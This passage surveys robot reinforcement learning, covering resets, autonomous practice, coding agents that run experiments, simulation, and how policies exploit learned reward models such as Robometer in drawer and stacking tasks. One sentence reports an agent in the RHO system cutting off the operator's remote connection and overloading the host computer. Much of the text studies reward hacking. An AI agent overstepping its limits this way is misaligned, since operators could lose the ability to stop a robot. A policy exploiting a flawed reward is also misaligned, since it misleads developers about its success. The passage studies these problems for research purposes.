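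No amount of video history helps if the camera never captures the result, for example because the gripper blocks the view. A person could ask for another view, but none of the 27 models that Liang, Lin and colleagues tested gave any sign that the decisive view was missing.

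## What does learning on a physical machine need besides a reward?

Once a robot has pushed a mug onto a coaster, someone has to move the mug away before the robot can practise again. Returning the scene to a starting state between episodes is called a reset. Singh and colleagues didn't need a reward formula for this task, but Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people still reset the scene by hand. Other laboratories automated the reset. QT-Opt's arms dropped objects back into the bin, Haarnoja and colleagues attached a motor to the valve, and Anusha Nagabandi and colleagues had a second robot pick up the balls that a robot hand had dropped.

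Robots can now do much of this work themselves and practise for hours with little help, but people have to prepare more in advance by recording demonstrations of undoing the task, fencing off and mapping the room, or setting up programs that find and move objects. A physical robot also needs limits that stop it from damaging itself or its surroundings, and a way to get help when it is stuck.

### Why practice without resets stalls

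Zhu and colleagues set three conditions for a robot that learns outside an instrumented laboratory. It must get all its information from its own sensors, judge its own attempts without a programmed reward, and learn without resets. They first combined existing parts that seemed to meet all three: soft actor-critic, camera images, and VICE as the reward. In simulation, this combination made no progress on a task in which a three-fingered hand had to move a loose object to a given position and angle.

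To find the cause, they changed one condition at a time. The table shows roughly how many samples the hand needed, with the simulator's true reward, before its average error during training fell below 0.15, which is the error for an object 2.5 centimetres and 9 degrees from its goal.

| What the policy received | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| Exact object position | 200,000 | 500,000 |
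| Camera images | 800,000 | Did not learn |

Using images and training without resets each slowed learning, and doing both stopped it. The 500,000 figure makes practice without resets look better than it was. When Zhu and colleagues tested those policies from 15 different starting positions, the errors were large. During training, the hand had moved the object to its goal and kept it there, where the reward was highest, so the policy had little experience with objects anywhere else. Resets also provide information about the task, because they put the robot in the states from which the policy will later have to succeed.

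### Disturbing the scene on purpose

An earlier remedy was to train a second policy, called a reset controller, to return the scene to one starting state. Zhu and colleagues argue that this leaves the main policy dependent on a narrow range of starting states. Their system, R3L, instead uses a second policy, called a perturbation controller, to disturb the scene. The main policy and the perturbation controller take turns, each acting for the same fixed number of steps.

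The perturbation controller earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states. To measure familiarity, the program creates a network f with random weights that never change, and trains a second network g to predict f's output on the images the robot has seen. The reward is the prediction error,

r(s) = ‖g(s) − f(s)‖²

The error is small for scenes that g has often trained on and usually large for new ones. Once the hand has explored one corner of the arena, the reward there falls, so the controller can get more reward by pushing the object elsewhere. R3L also compresses the camera images with a variational autoencoder, as RIG does. In simulation, versions without the autoencoder or without the perturbation controller did well on easier tasks but failed to learn to reposition the loose object.

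Zhu and colleagues then trained a physical three-fingered hand to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of a target angle and, as a separate task, to slide four beads along a rod until two were at each end. People supplied 200 goal images per task, which took less than an hour, and left the robot to train on its own. The resulting policies succeeded from nearly all starting positions, while policies trained without the perturbation controller failed from most. Training took 5 hours for one task and 17 for the other, though the figure captions are inconsistent about which took longer.

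Those tasks were forgiving because the valve was fixed in place and the beads were on a rod, so neither could leave the hand's reach. The loose object could have moved out of reach, but it was used only in simulation, inside a box. The physical runs also left out the autoencoder, so they tested the perturbation controller but not the complete system.

### Learning to undo the task

In a larger workspace, a controller that seeks novelty may carry objects far from where they are useful. Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Improving Robots*, found that this slowed R3L in simulation. Their method, MEDAL++, trains a forward policy to do the task and a backward policy to undo it. Before training, a person uses a game controller to record 50 demonstrations in each direction.

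Each policy has its own classifier C, trained as in VICE but with its own set of target states, and earns

r(s) = −log(1 − C(s))

The forward policy's targets are the last few states of the forward demonstrations. The backward policy's targets are mainly the rest of the states in those demonstrations. In a peg-insertion task, these include the peg on the table, in the gripper, and just above its hole. So the next forward attempt can begin at any stage of the task, sometimes one step from success, much like the simulated brick-stacking episodes that began with the brick almost in place.

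A Franka arm practised each of four tasks for 10 to 30 hours. The table compares its success rates over 50 trials with those of a policy that only imitated the forward demonstrations.

| Task | Imitation | MEDAL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cube, familiar starting positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasp a cube, new starting positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hang a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Cover a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
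| Insert a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

The gains are too large to be luck, although the rates are for the best saved version of each policy, which inflates the numbers in both columns. The policies learned to try again after a missed grasp or a failed insertion. Sharma and colleagues did not also train the physical arm with a person resetting the scene after every episode, so it is unclear how much performance was lost by having the arm do the resets itself.

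People also reset the scene throughout the first half hour to put varied data in the replay buffer. After that, they reset it about once an hour on average, though they sometimes left the robot alone for several hours. The robot could get stuck even in states it could physically have escaped, because it did not explore enough to find a way out.

### Several tasks and several robots

A robot learning many tasks may not need a separate policy to undo each one, because one task can undo another, as in FIND's reversible pairs. In *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021), several robots practised many tasks at once, such as picking up objects of a certain category, placing food on a plate, and covering or aligning objects. Users defined each task with examples of the desired outcome, and the robots used experience from one task to help learn others.

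*Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL* (Mendonca, Panov and colleagues, 2024) lists MT-Opt among the systems that rely on instrumented surroundings for resets, and credits the idea of subtasks that reset one another to separate work on robot hands. MT-Opt is therefore better evidence for sharing experience between tasks than for doing without resets.

Mendonca and colleagues trained Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, to move chairs, stand a long-handled dustpan upright and sweep a paper bag into a marked area. The robot alternated between two distant goals for the chair, so reaching one set up the next attempt. For sweeping, a second Spot picked up the bag and dropped it back near the start. Each training run took 8 to 15 hours. The final policies had an average success rate of 80%, with 80% at sweeping and 60% with the dustpan. Reinforcement learning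 without prior knowledge of the task never succeeded at sweeping, and a simple scripted behaviour succeeded 5% of the time.

This autonomy took considerable preparation. Spot practised in a pen with metal railings, about six by five metres, and the researchers first mapped the pen by walking the robot around it. A fixed camera helped Spot find objects, and before each episode it used ready-made software to go to the object and grasp it. Without these aids, Spot made no meaningful progress, and its arm could hit the wall or get stuck in the railings.

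The reward was also a formula again. For the chair's position, it was

r = −x + e^(−x) + e^(−10x)

where x is the distance from the chair to its goal. If x is in metres, the reward is about −0.6 at one metre, 1.2 at ten centimetres and 2 at the goal, so the last few centimetres count heavily. To measure x, one pretrained network located the chair from a text prompt, another marked its pixels, and a depth camera gave its position. For the paper bag, the prompt listed eight kinds of object, including "envelope" and "street sign", because the detector classified the bag differently as it changed shape. The program also discarded anything detected outside the pen, such as spare chairs. Pretrained detectors have made the perception problem much easier, but someone still adapts them to each task.

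### Force, space and spills

While a policy is still exploring, the robot will press against things it should not touch. SERL's spring-like controller limits the damage by capping the contact force. Limiting the workspace keeps the robot away from walls and people. Both limits also restrict what the policy can learn. For example, if the force cap is too low, the robot can't press a tight connector into its socket.

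A gentle, slow movement within both kinds of limit can still tip over a glass of water, leaving an irreversible state, one the robot can't undo by its own actions. *Leave no Trace* (2017) addresses this with a reset policy that has its own value function. Before the robot acts, the program estimates how likely the reset policy is to recover afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the attempt stops and the reset policy takes over. In the experiments, this greatly reduced manual resets and could reduce unsafe actions that led to irreversible states.

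The robot first has to learn which states are irreversible, presumably in part by reaching some of them. That may be acceptable for spilled water but not for a broken camera. Zhu and colleagues add that *Leave no Trace* assumes a true reward function, a reliable check of whether each reset worked, and a person who resets the scene after a certain number of failed attempts.

Such a count is a crude rule for when to call for help, since a robot facing a shattered glass should call at once. Sharma and colleagues mention a method by Xie and colleagues in which the agent asks for help when it is stuck and learns to avoid such states, but the results came only from simulation. How often physical robots call for help determines how many one person can look after. One person could in theory serve 30 robots if each needs a two-minute reset every hour, but only six if each needs one every 12 minutes.

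### Coding agents that run the trials

HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* describes a system that automates much of this work. The research behind it comes from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. In the paper, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, use coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, to conduct the experiments. There are eight stations, each with two robot arms and its own agent. (The first author also led the work on residual policies described earlier.)

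People help build the practice environment in the first stage, which the headline leaves out. They record a few minutes of successes and failures and state how accurate and fast the success check must be. The agent then writes the check, and people assess the result. For a zip tie, the program uses two camera views to check whether the strap passes through the head, because a single view could produce false positives. For a pin, it combines the image with the height of the gripper and the measured force. The reward is once again a program that finds objects in images, which Singh and colleagues wanted to avoid, although the agent now writes most of it.

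The agent also writes the reset routine. To reset a graphics card, the arm finds the motherboard and the slot, pulls the card out, uses the motor's torque to check its grip, and moves the card to a waiting position. Resets can return the robot to the start of the hardest step, so it doesn't spend practice time on the easy ones.

No one watches each arm, so the limits have to work unattended. If an arm leaves its permitted region, the episode counts as a failure and a reset begins. The gripper closes with limited force, so a misaligned part makes it stall instead of breaking something.

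In the second stage, the agents read the logs, change the training code and test each idea on the robots. They can choose between imitation, reinforcement learning and ordinary programs, and they copy useful changes from one another. They cannot alter the success check or the reset, so they cannot raise the score by editing the test.

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting zip ties, but the robot gets up to eight tries per rollout, so these rates cannot be compared directly with those of systems that count a single attempt. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded 44% of the time would reach 99% in eight tries. They are not independent, because the policy can react to its last failure, and Xiao and colleagues value this ability to recover.

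In the Push-T task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The agents solved it in about five hours with one robot and about two hours with eight, which raised the total robot time from about five hours to about 16. With more robots, the agents also spent more of their time reading each other's work while the robots stood idle, and the amount of text they processed grew faster than the number of robots.

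Giving an agent control of a robot adds risks that a force limit doesn't cover. ENPIRE's agents run commands without asking for approval and have unrestricted internet access, although each works in a sandbox, a restricted area of its computer. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a preliminary run of another system, RHO, in which an agent cut off the operator's remote connection and overloaded the host computer with new processes. No robot moved as a result, but an operator who has lost the connection may be unable to stop a robot remotely.

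### Practice in the world or in a simulator

Simulation avoids most of these difficulties. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder (2026) expects robot learning to develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning, which for robots would happen in simulation. He is confident that the winning approach will be "real to sim to real", in which developers copy real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, train the policy there and transfer it to the physical robot.

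Speed is an obvious reason to train in simulation. Sharma and colleagues concede that collecting data on a real robot is slow even when the robot works alone. Their arm took 10 to 30 hours to gather about 300,000 steps, whereas a simulator can run thousands of episodes a minute. *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), a blog post by a Google researcher, adds that simulated experiments are easier to reproduce, raise fewer safety concerns, and don't require anyone to maintain thousands of robots that wear out at different rates.

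A simulator can also save a state and return to it exactly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, controlled simulated robots. It succeeded 28% of the time when it could not reset the scene and 53% of the time with unlimited resets and saved states. The benchmark tested a coding agent, not reinforcement learning, but it shows how much unlimited resets can help.

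The main objection to simulation concerns contact, because small errors in friction or stiffness can determine whether a plug slides in or jams. Sharma and colleagues chose cloth and a soft peg partly because soft objects are hard to simulate. All three coding agents that Xiao and colleagues tested solved the Push-T task in simulation, but two failed on the real version, where friction and the movement of objects varied between trials. This was only one task, and the agents were writing control programs by trial and error. A policy trained across many simulated variations might have transferred better.

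Simulation doesn't remove the engineering either. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* that simulation has led to major progress, but that current methods still need extensive work on rewards, training schedules and demonstrations for each task. Someone must still decide what to reward and build an accurate simulated copy of the scene.

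Physical practice is also faster than it first appears if the robot starts with some skill. HIL-SERL needed one to six hours for most tasks, and PARTS improved a pretrained policy in under half an hour. At that pace, practising one difficult insertion on the real machine may take less work than simulating its contacts. Simulation makes more sense when a policy must work in thousands of different kitchens, because even half an hour in each of 10,000 would take 5,000 robot-hours.

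## How does a policy come to exploit a learned reward, and can this be predicted?

In 2017, in work on human comparisons by Christiano and colleagues, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which the people judging its clips mistook for a grasp. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the raters' single viewpoint. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate.

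In this case, the reward network could predict the raters' answers perfectly and still reward the wrong thing, because the answers were wrong. In other cases, people would judge the behaviour correctly but the network misjudges it. Either way, training makes a behaviour more common if it scores higher than what the policy would otherwise do. Researchers who know what kind of failure to look for can often predict the problem by scoring a few hundred of the policy's attempts before training starts. The best evidence for this is a preprint from October 2026, in which a robot arm learned to open the wrong drawer while its success rate rose.

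### A rising reward without a single success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) produced a simple case of exploitation with a pretrained vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. They gave the model a task instruction and video of a simulated arm attempting a nut-assembly task, then asked whether the arm had succeeded. The yes-or-no answer was the only reward. Over five training runs, the reward rose but the policy never completed the task.

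The model often output "yes" as soon as the arm had picked up the nut. Picking up a nut is easier than assembling it, so a policy is likely to learn to do that first. Once the policy receives the full reward for a pick-up, finishing the assembly does not increase its reward.

Gumbsch and colleagues repaired this by changing the instruction and leaving the model alone. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts from three to ten demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. A program cuts each demonstration off after every step, so a demonstration of 100 steps yields 100 clips, most of them showing an unfinished task. A second model looks at a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the reward model's wrong answers, and proposes a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it raises

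TNR + 0.01 × TPR

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the reward model rejects, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The small weight on TPR makes false positives a far more serious error than false negatives.

In a can-moving task, the model given the original instruction accepted every clip that showed the task finished, but also 26.1% of those that didn't, for a score of 0.749. After 100 rounds of rewording the instruction, the model accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones, for a score of 1.007. A policy trained on the new reward gets no reward for nearly a third of its successes, but it can still learn from the rest.

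The objective is flawed because an instruction that made the model reject everything would score 1.000, almost as much as the best instruction found. A search that reaches such an instruction rarely recovers, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran the search ten times for each task and kept the best result.

The rewording improved the policies as well as the scores. On four simulated tasks, it raised success rates by up to 40% over the original instruction, while RoboReward achieved no meaningful success on any of them. On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about as high as with a hand-defined success check.

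Some of the new instructions fit the model's errors better than they describe the scene. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because of how the stick looks next to the gripper. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that such wording may stop working if the lighting or the camera changes. The clips also come only from successful demonstrations cut short, so they show many unfinished tasks but never an arm completing the task with the wrong object.

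### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* studies that kind of failure by fine-tuning a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An episode counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open, and as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The simulator tracks each drawer's position, so a program could label every episode correctly without using the reward model.

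The researchers started with a policy trained only on demonstrations and trained it further with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 episodes. In some runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the end of the episode. In the control runs, it was how far the middle drawer had really opened ("true completion" in the table). They also tried RoboReward 8B and the training recipe that Robometer's developers recommend, which rewards progress and ends an episode once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6.

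The table gives the rates after training. The simulator figures come from 512 test episodes per policy, averaged over three to five training runs, and those for the physical arm come from 120 trials per row. The last row is for a repair explained later in this section.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulator | Wrong object, simulator | Success, physical arm | Wrong object, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
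| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Robometer, recommended recipe | 22.9% | 25.2% | – | – |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, other drawers put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer as the reward, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. With true completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.6. The policy, the drawers and the training algorithm were the same, so the extra wrong-object failures came from the reward. Wrong-object failures increased more in all five Robometer runs than in any of the five true-completion runs. If the reward made no difference, a split this clean in either direction would occur 0.8% of the time, in 2 of the 252 ways to divide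 ten runs into two groups of five.

The success rate rose from 17% to 27%, so a developer who watched only that number would have had no reason to worry. The recommended recipe gave no protection either. In a related experiment on the same task, the recipe's test for ending an episode fired on 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes.

The researchers tested the trained policies on a real arm and a matching cabinet without further training. Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, more often than they succeeded. This rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than for policies trained on true completion, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 25 points. The increase is therefore probably real on the physical arm, but its size is uncertain. The differences in success between the two rewards are too small to interpret.

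The researchers also started from a second policy that had already been trained on learned rewards, and used a different arrangement of drawers. Robometer again raised both success and wrong-object failures, but the gap from the control was smaller, at 5.3 points.

### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

Before training, a developer would normally test whether the reward model can tell successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's drawer episodes looked good at 0.850, but it was 0.539, barely better than chance, when the only failures included were wrong-object ones.

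The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the starting policy's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, such as an arm that never got a drawer open. Robometer recognised the other failures easily, with an AUROC of 0.914. The average is then

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

where 0.17 is the share of wrong-object failures among all failures. Even a model that ranked every wrong-object failure above every success would have an overall AUROC of about 0.76 on these episodes. From the second starting policy, Robometer did rank most of them that way. Over all the episodes collected in that experiment, 13 of the 16 with the highest scores were wrong-object failures, yet the overall AUROC was 0.813.

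To find out what Robometer had missed, the researchers scored the same videos against different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, nearly all scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02, so the model did respond to the kind of action. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, videos of the arm opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and videos of it opening the top drawer averaged 0.60. The new instruction should have reversed this ranking but did not. RoboReward 8B made the same error by a smaller margin.

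Robometer's training included videos paired with instructions for other tasks. In most of these pairs, the video probably shows a different action or different objects from those in the instruction, so a model can learn to reject them without working out which of two similar drawers the instruction means. *CriticHack* recommends adding failures in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

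### Which outcomes become more common

Training raised the probability of both successes and wrong-object failures, even though the reward model scores these failures slightly lower. This can be explained by the form of the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the original probability of each behaviour by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The table applies this to the drawer task with β = 0.5, which makes the multiplier exp(2r). The average rewards for successes and wrong-object failures are Robometer's, and the 0.18 for other failures is derived from its average of 0.32 over all episodes.

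| Outcome | Share before | Average reward | exp(2r) | Share after reweighting | Share after actual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% | 48% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, while the low-scoring failures that made up most of the starting policy's episodes become rarer. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average over all episodes. That overall average started at 0.32, and wrong-object failures scored 0.61. As β shrinks and the reweighting gets stronger, their share keeps growing until the overall average reaches 0.61. In this example, they peak at about 37% of episodes, and then successes start to replace them.

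The close match with actual training is partly due to the choice of β. The example also gives every episode in a class the same reward, whereas real rewards vary within a class. The paper's calculation reweights each of the 512 episodes by its own reward and sets β so that the average reward rises as much as it did in training. It predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. Over eight training runs, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The calculation leaves out any new behaviour that training produces, which may explain why the prediction for wrong-object failures was too low.

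The spread of scores within a class matters most under strong optimisation, because the highest scores dominate. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise inputs, a simpler form of the noise steering described earlier. In one of these runs, training on Robometer raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes and cut successes from 12 to 4. Training on true completion reached 54 successes from the same start. With some of the noise inputs, the policy reliably opened the wrong drawer and got the highest scores, so the selector learned to choose them. A developer would notice this more familiar form of exploitation because success falls.

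### Predictions on a stacking task

The researchers came up with the drawer explanation partly after seeing the results, so they tested it on a second task before training. A simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red. Stacking the decoy counted as a wrong-object failure.

The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position on the table, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Training therefore traded correct stacks against decoy stacks, and decoy stacks would increase only if they scored higher than correct stacks, not just higher than the average episode. Robometer happened to score stacks higher when the cube came from the lower of the two positions. With the near-red decoy in the lower position, decoy stacks scored 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted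 that training would increase decoy stacks. With the two cubes swapped, decoy stacks scored 0.52 and correct stacks 0.73, so they predicted no increase.

Training on Robometer raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and eliminated them in the swapped one. Training on a reward for true success eliminated them in both. In a third arrangement, the target stayed in the upper position but the policy trained with both colours of decoy. Robometer gave stacks of the blue decoy low scores, which shifted its scores overall to favour the target's position. The researchers predicted no increase in decoy stacks, and training again eliminated them.

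The same reward model, task and training algorithm gave opposite results depending on the positions of two cubes. A developer who tested only the swapped arrangement would have concluded that Robometer was a safe reward for stacking.

### A check before training

To apply the rule, the developer runs the starting policy, labels each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores it with the proposed reward. Training will probably make wrong-object failures more common if their average score is higher than the average for all episodes (in the drawer task) or for correct stacks (in the stacking task).

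| Task and reward | Average reward, wrong object | Average reward, comparison | Prediction | Wrong-object failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recommended recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase | 17% → 20% |
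| Stacking, near-red decoy in lower position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in upper position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, both decoys in lower position | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

The check was right in all seven cases, and in two more that tested the repair described next. The researchers made seven of these nine predictions before training. The other two cases, the drawer experiments with Robometer's plain success score, had given them the idea for the rule.

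The check predicts only the direction of the change. The second starting policy had the widest gap in average reward among the drawer experiments but the smallest increase in wrong-object failures, so a developer who gets a warning can't tell from the size of the gap how bad the problem will be.

The check needs 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Where no simulator can supply the labels, a person can label the videos. On recordings of the starting policy on the physical arm, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.59, against 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have flagged this failure there too. The check covers only failures that someone has thought of in advance, so a developer who had labelled only wrong-object failures would have had no warning about a hand that hovers in front of the camera.

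### Putting the other objects back

When the check raises an alarm, the reward has to change. A wrong-object failure scores well because the video shows something moving in roughly the right way, so the researchers removed that movement from the video. After each episode, a program loads the recorded simulator state, returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, re-renders the images, and gives them to Robometer. If the arm has wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new images show an arm near a cabinet whose upper drawer has not moved.

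On the starting policy's drawer episodes, this cut the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Policies trained on the new reward did about as well as those trained on true completion, both in simulation and on the physical arm. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had made things worse, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

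In one control, rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from returning the objects. A second control set the reward to zero whenever another object had moved. After training with this rule on the drawer task, the arm succeeded in only 25 of 512 episodes, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes also moved another drawer by more than a millimetre.

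The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore a past state and a list of the objects that each instruction names. A robot learning on a real table cannot restore a past state or photograph a scene that never existed. An image-editing model could perhaps fill the gap, though its mistakes would become part of the reward. The repair also hides every side effect on other objects. If the arm knocked over a glass on the way to the drawer, the new images would show the glass standing. In the drawer experiments, the arm disturbed the upper drawer no more often than after training on a reward for true completion, but that reward also ignored the upper drawer.

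### How far the result reaches

The evidence covers two simulated tasks, one of which was also run on a physical arm, with up to eight training runs per reward. All reinforcement learning took place in simulation. *CriticHack* is a new preprint, so reviewers and other laboratories have had little time to check it.

Both starting policies for the drawer task were weak, and the mechanism depends on having many low-scoring failures. Suppose instead that a policy already succeeds 70% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time and fails in other ways 16% of the time, with the same average rewards as before. The overall average reward is then 0.56. Wrong-object failures still score above it, but reweighting by exp(2r) raises their share only from 14% to about 15%, while success rises to 78%. A pretrained policy that usually succeeds may therefore suffer much less than the policies in these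 experiments, at least while training stays gentle. However, *CriticHack* cites 2022 work in which Alexander Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more effectively. Neither point has been tested directly on a strong robot policy in the work covered here.

### When can no policy exploit a reward?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) examines what would rule out exploitation completely. It compares a true reward, which measures what people want, with a proxy, which the policy trains on. It defines the proxy as unhackable if raising the expected return under the proxy can never lower the expected return under the true reward.

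This is an extremely strong condition. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. A policy can therefore offset fewer visits to one state with more visits to another. The drawer task shows what goes wrong if the true reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. One policy succeeds half the time and otherwise fails without opening a drawer. Its true return is 0.50, and its average Robometer score is 0.41. Another policy succeeds 40% of the time and opens the wrong drawer the other 60%. Its true return is lower, at 0.40, but its average Robometer score is higher, at 0.62.

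Making the reward model more accurate reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose wrong-object failures scored 0.19 and other failures 0.18. A policy that succeeded 49% of the time and otherwise opened the wrong drawer would score 0.4105, while one that succeeded 50% of the time and otherwise did nothing would score 0.4100. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy may randomise freely, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a policy can learn nothing from a constant reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes an exception, a proxy that is the true reward on a different scale. Useful unhackable pairs always exist if the choice is limited to a finite set of policies, but a neural network that outputs probabilities is not limited in this way.

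*Correlated Proxies* considers this definition too restrictive to be useful and proposes a threshold instead. The proxy must first be correlated with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the one before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the remaining condition as

J(π*) < J(π_ref)

where J is the true return, π* is the best policy according to the proxy, and π_ref is the reference policy. Reward hacking, in this sense, means that optimising the proxy leaves the robot worse off than before.

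The two definitions give different results for the drawer task. Under the strict one, Robometer is hackable, as is any imperfect reward model. Under the threshold definition, the selector that went from 12 successes to 4 clearly counts as hacking, but the main experiment would not if the trained policy were compared with the starting one, because success rose. Yet the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often, in a quarter of its attempts instead of a seventh, and a household could reasonably object to that. The threshold definition misses this change because the true return counts only successes and treats all failures alike.

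Neither definition can be used to predict whether training will find the behaviour that exploits a reward. That depends on the starting policy and the algorithm, which is why the check examines episodes from the actual policy. Similarly, Lukas Fluri and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper cited by *CriticHack* that low training error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret, which is how far the trained policy's true return falls short of the best possible. The error is an average over the training data, whereas the regret depends on the states the trained policy visits. More accurate reward models did tend to produce better policies in the simulated experiments of Lee and colleagues. Developers can therefore expect accuracy to help on average, but it doesn't rule out a bad result in a particular case.

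### Comparing the defences

The most common defence is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to where it started. It slows both exploitation and useful learning. In training from the second starting policy, success had risen by 3.1 points and wrong-object failures by 2.0 points after 20 rounds. After 40 rounds, success was up 8.4 points and wrong-object failures 3.8. Stopping halfway would have avoided nearly half of the extra wrong-object failures but lost almost two-thirds of the improvement in success. Policies trained on better rewards moved at least as far from the same start without any increase in wrong-object failures, so distance alone did not cause the increase. A penalty is still useful against rare behaviour with extreme scores, such as the selector's noise inputs, because it limits how much probability the policy can shift there.

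Ensembles use several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the reward may be wrong. A program can lower the reward where the models disagree or, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues, ask a person about those cases. This works for errors that differ from one model to the next. On the drawer, Robometer and RoboReward both scored wrong-object failures almost as high as successes, so an ensemble of the two would not have detected the error. Both build on Qwen3-VL, which may be part of the reason. Several copies of one model, trained on the same videos, seem even more likely to make the same errors.

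Fresh negatives, which are failures that the policy actually produces, address the reward model's errors directly. *CriticHack* trained a small success classifier for the drawer task on 384 labelled episodes. Three-quarters of these came from policies in earlier experiments, including some that had been exploiting a learned reward. With this classifier as the reward, training from the second starting policy raised success by 15.8 points, nearly twice the gain with Robometer, and did not increase wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score did not improve the result further. For a single task, a classifier trained on a few hundred labels thus worked better than a general model trained on a million episodes. The simulator supplied these labels, though a person could label as many videos in a day. The advantage disappears if a robot has to learn hundreds of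 tasks and each one needs its own labels.

VICE, which gets its negative examples without labels, should also lower the score of a wrong-drawer episode, because such episodes never appear among the examples of success. Nobody tested it on this task, and it would still have trouble with mislabelled successes.

Querying a human during training takes less human effort than labelling every episode, if the right episodes are chosen. Asking about the highest-scoring ones, as VICE-RAQ does with images, would have exposed the drawer problem almost at once, since 13 of Robometer's top 16 episodes showed the wrong drawer. Asking about episodes on which an ensemble's predictions disagree might have missed it. Queries also have to continue while the policy is changing, as the endless Pong rallies in the work of Christiano and colleagues showed.

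Changing the schedule of queries does not help if the person cannot see the error. More comparisons from the same camera would have made the reward network more confident in rewarding the hovering hand. On a physical robot, a second camera could show depth, as the white lines did, and a force sensor in the gripper would show whether it was holding anything. These sensors would bring back some of the instrumentation that learned rewards were meant to replace, but only to check the person's judgments.

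## If the success signal is correct, what is still left unspecified?

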